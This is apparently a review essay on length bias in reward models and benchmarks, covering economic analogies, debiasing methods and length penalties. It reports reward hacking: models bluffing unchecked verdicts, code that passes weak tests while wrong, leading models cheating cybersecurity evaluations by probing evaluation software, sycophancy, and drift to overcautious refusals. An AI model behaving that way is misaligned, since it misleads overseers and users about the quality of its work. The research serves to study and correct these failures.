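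People can settle these questions with enough effort. The dataset's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. That is affordable for a benchmark, but much less so for the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness in reading and programming tasks. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the explanations were often unconvincing and many judges said they were unsure. This multitask distortion would discourage a laboratory that competes for users' votes from rewarding correctness alone.

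These experiments used small models from 2023, and judges may now have better help. Language models can criticise an answer or debate one another to point out its errors. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such methods on errors that mislead people.

Judges could also examine a model's internal activations instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations. It detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

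Bottman and Oblomkov had more success in 2026 with logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and kept it fixed while the model was trained to give false answers. Given one statement that followed and one that did not, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time. But its original cutoff no longer worked, and the probe misclassified more than half of the statements that did not follow. Fitting such a probe also requires examples with known answers, which are scarce for the questions that judges find hardest.

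### Gaming the check

A program that checks output can be easier to satisfy than its designers intended. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, code had to pass only the two simplest of about 34 tests to earn the reward, because people also tend to check code with a few simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. Judges accepted 48% of its wrong programs, up from 30% before training. When code had to pass every test to earn the reward, the judges' confidence became a better guide to whether programs worked.

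Even a large set of tests can miss a fault. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when a model is rewarded for a verdict that can't be checked. They showed models short Python functions and asked whether each was correct. A model could say that a function was buggy and give an input that made it fail, which earned a reward of r if a program confirmed the failure. It could also say that the function was correct and earn b without any check, even if the function was buggy.

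If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p and the reward for finding one is r, an honest attempt gets an average reward of pr. Honesty is therefore the better strategy when pr is greater than b, the reward for bluffing. One coding model had a p of 0.735. If both verdicts had a reward of 1, this model would get more reward by bluffing unless r were raised above 1.36. Across seven sets of experiments with logic, code and mathematics, many runs with pr well below b ended with the model bluffing almost every time, but no run with pr above b did.

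Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on how quickly the model improved. When pr was 5% below b in the logic puzzles, all four runs first moved towards bluffing and then recovered as honest attempts became more accurate. In a comparison group, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All of those runs ended in bluffing because more accurate attempts did not receive more reward.

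Increasing the reward for confirmed bugs eventually did harm. When pr was three times b, two coding models recognised only about half of the correct functions, down from roughly three-quarters or more before training. The updates that taught them to find bugs in faulty functions also made them report bugs in correct ones.

In the coding task, the bluff is shorter than an honest attempt, which has to include a failing input. A reward with no length bias can therefore teach a model to do too little work. A developer who monitored only wordiness might mistake the shorter answers for an improvement.

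Models that can use tools may attack the check itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a model is cheating when it breaks the rules of an evaluation or goes outside its permitted scope. According to The Decoder, every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations without being prompted to. Some searched the web for solutions, and some probed the evaluation software for the answers.

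AISI considers its counts lower bounds because its automated cheating monitor may miss some cases. It also found that training techniques, as well as capability, substantially affect how models cheat. The cheating occurred in evaluations, but a model that found the same shortcuts during training would earn reward for them.

### Tasks that suit payment for output

Safelite's piece rate worked because the company could count windows, find faults soon and trace them to an installer. School mathematics is similar because a program can check the final answer immediately. A verifiable reward removes length bias from such tasks, as long as the training method doesn't reintroduce it by dividing by length. Verifiable rewards also suit code to the extent that the tests cover what users need, and factual reports if a grader can check enough of their claims.

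Advice on a difficult letter is much less suitable for checks and rubrics. Its quality depends on tone and on how the recipient reacts, which a grader cannot look up. A rubric can require the advice to mention an apology, but it cannot easily ensure that the apology sounds sincere. Developers still need a learned judge for such requests, and any length bias in its judgements remains.

Many tasks require both measurable and unmeasurable work. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the two to different people, but this is hard to do when a single answer contains both code and an explanation. A developer could instead give 1 point for passing the tests and add a reward model's score at a fifth of its usual weight. If padding raises that score by half a point, it adds only 0.1 to the total reward. With β at 0.1, training would still favor the padded answer, but it would multiply that answer's odds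 by about 2.7, compared with 148 at full weight.

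## Discounting length when scoring answers

When a task still needs a learned judge, developers can leave the length of the policy's answers unrestricted and reduce how much length counts toward the score. An employer can do the same by recording an associate's hours but giving them less weight in the promotion decision. Choosing the weight is difficult because people respond to whatever weight the evaluator sets.

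### Why an evaluator should underweight the cue

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies evaluators whose data come from people who want a good result, such as colleges that look at test scores. Applicants differ in aptitude, which colleges want to know, and in how much they can raise their scores by preparing.

Suppose a teacher has to estimate students' knowledge from the length of their essays. If nobody padded, length would reveal knowledge exactly, and each extra unit of length would deserve one mark. But once the teacher gives β marks per unit, a student writes

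$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma$$

where x is the essay's length, η is the student's knowledge and γ is the student's readiness to pad. Let η and γ vary equally and be unrelated. The teacher can allow for the average amount of padding, but cannot tell which students padded more than average.

The best weight for reading essays written under a weight of β is 1/(1 + β²). A teacher who starts at 1 and re-estimates the weight after each batch of essays will move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settle at 0.68, where the weight that produced the essays is also the best one for reading them. Frankel and Kartik prove that the teacher would do better to commit to a lower weight, 0.59 in this example. The table shows the average squared error in the marks.

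| Marks per unit of length | Error because padding hides knowledge | Error because the weight is wrong for these essays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores padding) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (re-estimated until it settles) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores length) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A small reduction in the weight from 0.68 makes the teacher's reading of the essays only very slightly less accurate. It also reduces padding, and that benefit outweighs the lost accuracy.

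However, the teacher will find it hard to keep to 0.59. Essays written under that weight contain less padding, so the best weight for grading them is 0.74. Students who expect the teacher to give in will pad more, and the weight will end up back at 0.68. A manager who has promised to discount hours faces the same temptation when two candidates for promotion seem equally good. Competition increases the temptation because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals.

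This difficulty doesn't arise with a reward model, because its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. A developer who builds in a low weight on length is committed to it until the run ends. But developers who retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons, and re-estimate the weight from the data each time, repeat the process that led the teacher to 0.68.

The result depends on students differing in how much they pad. If they all padded equally, the teacher could subtract the padding, as in signal jamming. Underweighting doesn't improve accuracy in a standard rat race either, because the evaluator can infer each type exactly under single crossing, but it would still reduce the wasted hours. Underweighting therefore works better for length than for hours in a rat race, provided that some answers contain more padding than others for reasons unrelated to their quality.

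### Adjusting the rankings

The simplest place to discount length is in a ranking of finished models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In its original form, models could gain a lot by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fitted the judge's preferences with

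$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

where θ is the strength of each model, ℓ is the length of its answer, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and the last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function makes each further word matter less. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. This is legitimate if the judge's response to length is separate from its response to content, so that removing one leaves the other intact.

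The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The baseline, a GPT-4 model from late 2023, had won 23% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 42% and 52%. An older GPT-4 model with short answers rose 20 places, while several preference-trained open models fell. Dubois and colleagues think the open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

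The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But arena voters favour long answers too, so this mainly suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length more than the voters did.

A discount can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the failures to short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain brought it down to 12.2%.

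The arena adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the rankings: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature f, the formula uses a rescaled version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

so that a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates a coefficient for each feature along with a strength for each model, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

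Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold type. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a feature in the regression can pick up the effect of one that is missing.

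The arena has since extended the method. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and emotional tone. The site, now called Arena, reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that in May 2026 it began to correct for two biases in comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

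An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so Arena can safely subtract the whole effect of position. But LMSYS warned that worked reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression attributes some of the improvement to length.

### Changing how the reward model learns

Developers have to correct the reward model to change what a policy learns from its reward, because adjusting a ranking doesn't change that. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results when they balanced the preference data by length. Later methods change the training itself.

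ODIN gives the reward model two output layers. Training makes one correlate with length and the other score quality with as little correlation with length as possible. Developers then discard the first and train the policy on the second. The method assumes that length and reward are linearly related, and that a good quality score should be uncorrelated with length.

Zhao and colleagues dropped the first assumption because the curve they fitted to rewards was not a straight line. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small second model that predicts an answer's reward from its length alone. Next, they trained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small model's predictions. They alternated between training the two models so that the small one could detect any remaining dependence on length.

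The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5, people chose the longer answer | Qwen2.5, people chose the shorter | Gemma2, people chose the longer | Gemma2, people chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because the fitted curve lost about as much on the first kind of pair as it gained on the second. The policies improved more clearly. When Qwen2.5 was trained with DPO on the corrected reward model's choices, its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 when it was trained on the standard model's choices. Even without a correction for length, GPT-4 preferred the shorter answers to the starting policy's 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the longer ones.

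Wang and colleagues cannot directly enforce their strict standard, that length alone must never change a reward. Their causal method instead enforces something that follows from it under their assumptions: rewards should have the same distribution at every length. Wang and colleagues sort answers into bands by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

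Here P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in band m, MMD measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If good answers are usually longer, this penalty pushes the reward model to score some of them too low. Suppose raters chose 70% of the long answers in a dataset and 40% of the short ones. The penalty would push both groups towards the same average score, even if the long answers were better. Wang and colleagues also tried a milder version, which compares long and short answers separately among those raters chose and those they rejected. Long answers can then score higher on average because raters chose more of them. But if raters chose some of them merely for being long, the milder version keeps that bias.

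In their tests on length, policies trained with either version beat the starting policy more often than policies trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty did. A test on flattery measured the effect more precisely. They built a dataset in which 80% of the preferred answers began with "Yes, you are right." After training with a standard reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of the test prompts. The figure was 63% with the full version and 20% with the milder one. The milder version probably did better because the phrase was in fact correlated with correct answers in this dataset, and the full version had to work against that correlation.

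### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and developers often use one that someone else has built. They can instead correct its scores afterwards. Locally weighted regression estimates the usual reward at each length from answers of similar length, then subtracts it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b\big(\ell(y)\big)$$

Suppose answers of about 200 tokens have an average reward of 1.0 and those of about 400 tokens average 1.6. If we subtract the average for each length, a 400-token answer with a reward of 1.7 scores 0.1, while a 200-token answer with a reward of 1.2 scores 0.2 and ranks higher. This method assumes that the whole difference between the two averages is length bias.

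Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this correction on the reward model FsfairX. On the RewardBench benchmark, the correction raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 86% when the better answer was shorter, and lowered it only from 95% to 93% when the better answer was longer.

The results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers, were less encouraging. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on the easy comparisons, where the better answer also has the more polished style, and rose from 50% to 80% on the hard ones, where the better answer is plainer. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%. The correction had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

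To avoid this trade-off, Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words repeated from the question. They then hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. This removes the bias without harm if the neurons carry little information about quality.

The method did little harm, but it also corrected very little of the length bias in FsfairX. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, and accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench fell slightly. Policies trained on the edited model's choices won somewhat more often against GPT-4 Turbo, but their answers were about as long as before, so the edit may have helped in some other way.

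### Which biases remain in 2026

Fein and colleagues also edit a reward model's internal representations, but they remove a direction instead of fixing individual neurons. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, just before it calculates the score. They average this list over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents padding. They subtract each answer's component along it:

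$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

When α is 1, the formula removes the component completely. The method assumes that the model represents padding along roughly one direction and that this direction encodes little else that is useful.

They applied the method to several biases in five reward models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard.

| Bias | What Fein and colleagues found | Effect of the correction |
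|---|---|---|
| Length | All five models had a bias, but some favoured long answers and others short ones. | The average strength of the correlation between length and reward, among answers to the same prompt, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. |
| Dislike of hedging | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed uncertainty. | The bias shrank in all five models. |
| Position in a list of options | Results shifted by 2 to 28%, depending on where the right option stood. | The shifts shrank significantly in three models. |
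| Agreement with the user | The models preferred a user's wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right. | It could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. |
| Preference for certain language models' style | Correlations with reward averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. | Fein and colleagues consider this bias too complex for the method. |

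The length result comes from a realistic task in which each reward model ranked 64 answers to the same everyday request. The correction worked better here than subtracting a curve fitted to answers from many prompts, because such a curve can mix the effect of length with differences between prompts. But some corrections that pass tests like this one fail under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder than choosing among 64 answers does.

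For this test, Fein and colleagues estimated the direction from similar everyday requests. A direction estimated only from school mathematics transferred less reliably. On a broader benchmark, correcting with it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest model, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 in a newer one. The newer model penalises padding in mathematics, so the correction shifted its scores towards longer answers on all requests, including those where it already favoured them.

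The edits seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. With the length correction, the average on the broader benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out a loss of more than five points, but that margin is generous, since it equals the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

A related experiment shows that the same edit can remove a bias from one model and useful information from another. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence for correct answers. In one model, removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model's preference had depended partly on whether the answer was right.

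### Credit for completeness

Length may be informative in the same way, because a more complete answer usually takes more words. A method that removes every correlation between length and reward also removes the reward for completeness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their method, noting that people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long answers.

A version of this objection applies to Frankel and Kartik's model. Their argument for a lower weight assumes that the ability to inflate the measure is worthless to the evaluator. But a student who can easily find more to say may know more. In the essay example, once this ability makes up more than about 38% of what the teacher wants to measure, the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one. It can also be higher if the evaluator wants the extra output for its own sake.

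The quality lost to a full correction depends on how closely length tracks quality. The table shows this for the earlier example of a reward that adds half a point for each standard deviation of length. It gives the policy's gain in quality at the same divergence from the reference model, where a perfect reward would achieve 1.00. "Half" means subtracting half of the slope found by regressing reward on length.

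| Correlation of length with quality | No correction | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

If length is uncorrelated with quality, a full correction is ideal, but at a correlation of 0.6 it does more harm than the original bias. The half correction does well in every row, so it is safer for a developer who does not know the correlation. Frankel and Kartik also recommend a reduced weight instead of none, but their reason is how people who pad respond, which the table leaves out.

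Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a correction designed to remove all correlation with length may not remove all of it in practice. Their accuracy figures imply that the corrected Qwen2.5 model scored the longer answer higher about 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the standard model and 58% for people. The correction therefore removed the model's exaggeration of people's preference for longer answers but left the preference itself almost unchanged. The method cannot be used to determine whether the raters preferred completeness or padding.

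Fein and colleagues avoid much of the objection by comparing padded and concise versions of the same correct solution, so the direction they remove should represent wordiness rather than missing content. Such pairs are easy to make for school mathematics, where a short solution can be complete. They are harder to make for advice on a difficult letter, because a language model asked to lengthen the advice may add a useful suggestion.

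Another reply applies only to rankings. Dubois and colleagues present their correction as answering the specific question of which model would win at equal length, and a leaderboard can publish the corrected and uncorrected results side by side. Readers can then choose a ranking based on whether they want thorough or short answers. But a reward model has to give each answer a single score, so its developer must decide how much length should still count.

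The right length discount also varies between prompts, since a longer answer may help the history student but not the traveller. Zhao and colleagues describe ALBM, a 2025 method with a separate component that adjusts the reward based on the prompt.

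## Limits and penalties on length, and what optimisation does instead

A discount changes how the evaluator scores a long answer. Developers can also act on the policy itself by capping the length of its answers or penalising every token, much as a government can limit working hours or tax overtime.

### A cap in the hours example

In the worked example of the rat race, diligent workers put in three units of work to earn a premium of 2, although two units would be efficient for them. Suppose a law now forbids anyone to work more than two. Two units are too few to deter imitators, so both types work two and employers can no longer tell them apart. Everyone gets the average premium, which is 2p if p is the diligent share of the workforce. (This holds if at least a quarter are diligent. Below that, the shared premium is too small to be worth imitating for.)

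| | Diligent worker keeps | Other worker keeps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat race | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 2.25p |
| Cap of two units | 1 + 2p | 2p | 3p |

The average rises only if more than two-thirds of workers are diligent, and diligent workers gain only if they make up more than seven-eighths of the total. If nine in ten workers are diligent, they keep 2.8 and the others keep 1.8.

Employers pay the same total premium with or without the cap, so the two-thirds threshold depends only on wasted work. The cap saves each diligent worker the 0.25 lost on the third unit. But the others now work a second unit that costs them 1.5 and produces 1, so each of them wastes 0.5. The cap therefore reduces total waste only if diligent workers outnumber the others by more than two to one.

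The cap also has to apply to every employer. Otherwise a rival that could ask for longer hours would attract the diligent workers, as happened to the firm that paid everyone the same average premium.

A cap therefore reduces waste but also loses information. In this example, the loss doesn't lower the average payoff, because the information only decides who gets the premium. It would if employers also used the information to put people in suitable jobs. At nine in ten, the cap raises the average payoff by 0.175, so it does harm overall if this sorting is worth more than 0.175 per worker.

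Lost information matters more for a reward model than for these employers, because its whole purpose is to rank answers. But a reward model reads the entire answer, while the employers see only the hours, so a cap on length hides little about an answer that fits within it. The greater danger is that the cap removes content, such as a correct ninth cause of a war.

### Limits on hours and pages

Medical training provides the most evidence about real caps on working hours. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* traces the American rules to the death of Libby Zion in 1984, in a Manhattan hospital where fatigued residents (doctors in training) were caring for her. New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989. The national accreditation body limited residents to 80 hours a week in 2003 and cut first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours in 2011.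 It later withdrew the 16-hour rule.

*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, eight of them randomised trials. Across 25 pooled studies of deaths within 30 days, most of them observational, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death. The randomised trials found no significant effect. Residents' test scores mostly stayed the same. One study found that first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes after the 2011 rule, but a trial of that rule found more handoffs of patients between doctors and less time for teaching conferences.

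The trials suggest that hospitals could remove the longest shifts without clear harm to patients. They provide little evidence about signalling, because hospitals set residents' schedules and residents do not choose long shifts to impress anyone. None of the studies examined whether residents left their programmes or moved to less demanding specialties.

Journal page limits are a closer comparison for limits on model responses. *Page Limits on Economics Articles* (Card and DellaVigna, 2014) reports that the median length of papers in the top five economics journals grew by nearly 300% in four decades. In 2008 the American Economic Review stopped accepting submissions of more than 40 pages. It received as many new papers as before, and authors shortened and reformatted them to fit. The result was different at the Journal of the European Economic Association, which adopted a limit in 2009,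 so the effect may depend on how much authors want to publish in a particular journal.

Reformatting is a minor way to evade a page limit, since narrower margins fit the same words on fewer pages. A limit in tokens prevents this.

### Charging for tokens

Developers who train reasoning models with verifiable rewards often add a price for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, for an answer of |o| tokens:

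$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma\,|o| & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The number γ is small, so that a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. Even so, the paper reports that simply mixing the two rewards often makes models less accurate.

One reason is how GRPO handles such rewards. Let γ be 0.0001, and suppose a policy gets an easy question right four times, twice in 2,000 tokens and twice in 4,000. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The long answers are one standard deviation below the average, as two wrong answers out of four would be without the penalty, so training discourages long correct answers as strongly as wrong ones. Making γ ten times smaller doesn't change this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On a hard question with one right answer and three wrong ones, the right answer is 1.73 standard deviations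 above the average at any length that leaves it some reward. The penalty therefore has the strongest effect on questions the policy has already mastered. This is harmful because the policy learns to give shorter answers to hard questions too.

*ExpThink* (2026) shows how much the size of a length penalty matters. Its experiments varied how much reward a correct answer kept if it was too long. When such answers earned nothing, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short and mostly wrong answers. Its accuracy fell to 43.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark and 7.92% on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, far below its accuracy before this training. With the retained reward set to 0.5, it reached 82.2% and 28.8%, with averages of 1,417 and 5,350 tokens. Raising the setting to 0.7 added 2 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on most benchmarks but made answers over 50% longer. Whether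 that is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens.

Other methods vary the penalty by question or by step. *APR* (2026) describes several that set it by difficulty, for instance by using the shortest correct answer in a group as the target, or by estimating a question's difficulty from how often the policy gets it right. According to the paper, any penalty on total length may still remove necessary steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of distributing the penalty within an answer. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME problems. A penalty that varied from step to step cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at the same accuracy.

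In some tasks, longer outputs are no more accurate. In *ATLAS* (2026), on models that reason about images, outputs grew by 43.8% without the length penalty and accuracy did not improve. The same training rewarded the use of special tokens for visual reasoning, with a separate penalty for overusing them. The length penalty did not stop the model from exploiting this reward. When *ATLAS* removed only the penalty for overuse, the model inserted up to 18.7 special tokens per answer, and average accuracy fell from 51.3 to 47.0.

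*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises words that signal rechecking. It also penalises total length, because a model that avoids those words might still be wordy in other ways.

A penalty can also lower an inflated score. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name emotions, using a metric that gives a longer list more chances to match the right answer. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with increasingly strict penalties, all of which stopped the overlong lists. Some of the 0.8 points lost under the strictest penalty probably came from lucky guesses. Under that penalty, the reward also deteriorated during training.

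Length penalties work best when combined with a good measure of success. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe one of several pictures so that a listener could identify it. For each picture, they preferred the shortest successful description to any that was longer or failed. In games with people and photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter as the game went on, and listeners guessed right more often. A model trained only on success was more accurate overall, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. Training only on brevity also shortened the messages, but it made the model worse at communicating.

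### Limits that the user states

A user who wants a short answer can also ask for one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, tested whether models of the time complied. The researchers added a word limit to ordinary requests, set at the length of the shortest answer from three leading models. An answer over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

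They then trained models on comparisons with word limits in the prompt. If raters had preferred a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, the pair appeared twice. The first time, both answers met the limit and the longer one was still labelled better. The second time, the limit was between 100 and 300 words, so the shorter one was labelled better. One trained model answered a request for help with handwriting in 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80.

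This approach lets each user choose a length, so the traveller can ask for ten words and the history student for a page. But the same model wrote 456 words about handwriting when the prompt contained no limit, so a user who does not set one still gets a long answer.

### How large a penalty should be

The earlier jointly normal example can show what a penalty costs. There the reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. A penalty of λ per standard deviation leaves a weight of 0.5 − λ on length, and average length then changes in proportion to

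$$0.3 + (0.5 - \lambda)$$

A penalty of 0.5 cancels the bias exactly, but answers still grow because better answers tend to be longer. That tendency accounts for another 0.3, so stopping the growth takes a penalty of 0.8. The table compares penalties at the same divergence of 0.5 from a reference model whose answers average 200 words.

| Penalty | Gain in quality | Change in length (standard deviations) | Average words |
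|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | +0.64 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.30 | 224 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 153 |

A developer who raises the length penalty until answers stop growing has set it slightly too high, but making answers shorter than they were at the start is a much worse mistake.

Developers usually keep β fixed when they add a penalty, which can make even the ideal penalty seem harmful. With β at 1, the ideal penalty lowers the gain in quality from 1.15 to 1.00 because it narrows the spread of the rewards, so the policy moves less far.

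### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Unlike this example, real reward models have several misleading features. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens to the others when developers correct one. They call a correction reward bias substitution if it moves optimisation pressure from the feature it targets to another misleading one. Their definition compares the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected reward, at the same β.

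| True quality | Other misleading features stay the same | Another misleading feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition is broad. Any change in another feature counts as a side effect, even a reduction in flattery. And because β stays fixed, the ideal penalty of 0.5 in the example above would count as an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues recognise the problem of scale and recommend rescaling the corrected reward.

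As an example of substitution, suppose the reward model also rewards a confident tone, and longer answers tend to sound less confident because they contain more hedging, with a correlation of −0.4 between length and confidence. With β at 1, the half-point reward for length lowers average confidence by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. A length penalty of 0.5 cancels this effect, so confidence rises by 0.2 even though the reward for confidence has not changed. A penalty of 0.8 raises it by 0.32.

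Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps on everyday requests. They used a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, running each setting four times. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and trivia questions from TriviaQA, which it had to answer in its own words with a stated probability of being right.

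| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer to everyday requests (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with a penalty of 8.

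The penalty must have caused the loss of accuracy, because training without it left accuracy unchanged. A smaller change to the policy does not easily explain the loss, since a policy that merely moved less would have stayed near its original accuracy of 0.56, and this one fell well below it. A developer who monitored only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the training a complete success.

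The evidence that optimisation pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy probably earned more reward by sounding confident, since reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers and a length penalty discourages hedging, but they did not test this. If the penalty instead damaged the model's recall of facts, the result would be closer to overcorrection. The four runs with the largest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

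Flattery might also replace length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described their behaviour on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

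The behaviour that replaces length may also differ between policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to other models, and those policies drifted towards overcautious refusals.

### Corrections that pass their own tests

Discounts on length can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections on five reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The first correction, the locally weighted regression, subtracts the usual reward at each length. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation.

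On everyday requests, the regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to everyday requests, while all five models favoured longer answers to school mathematics problems.

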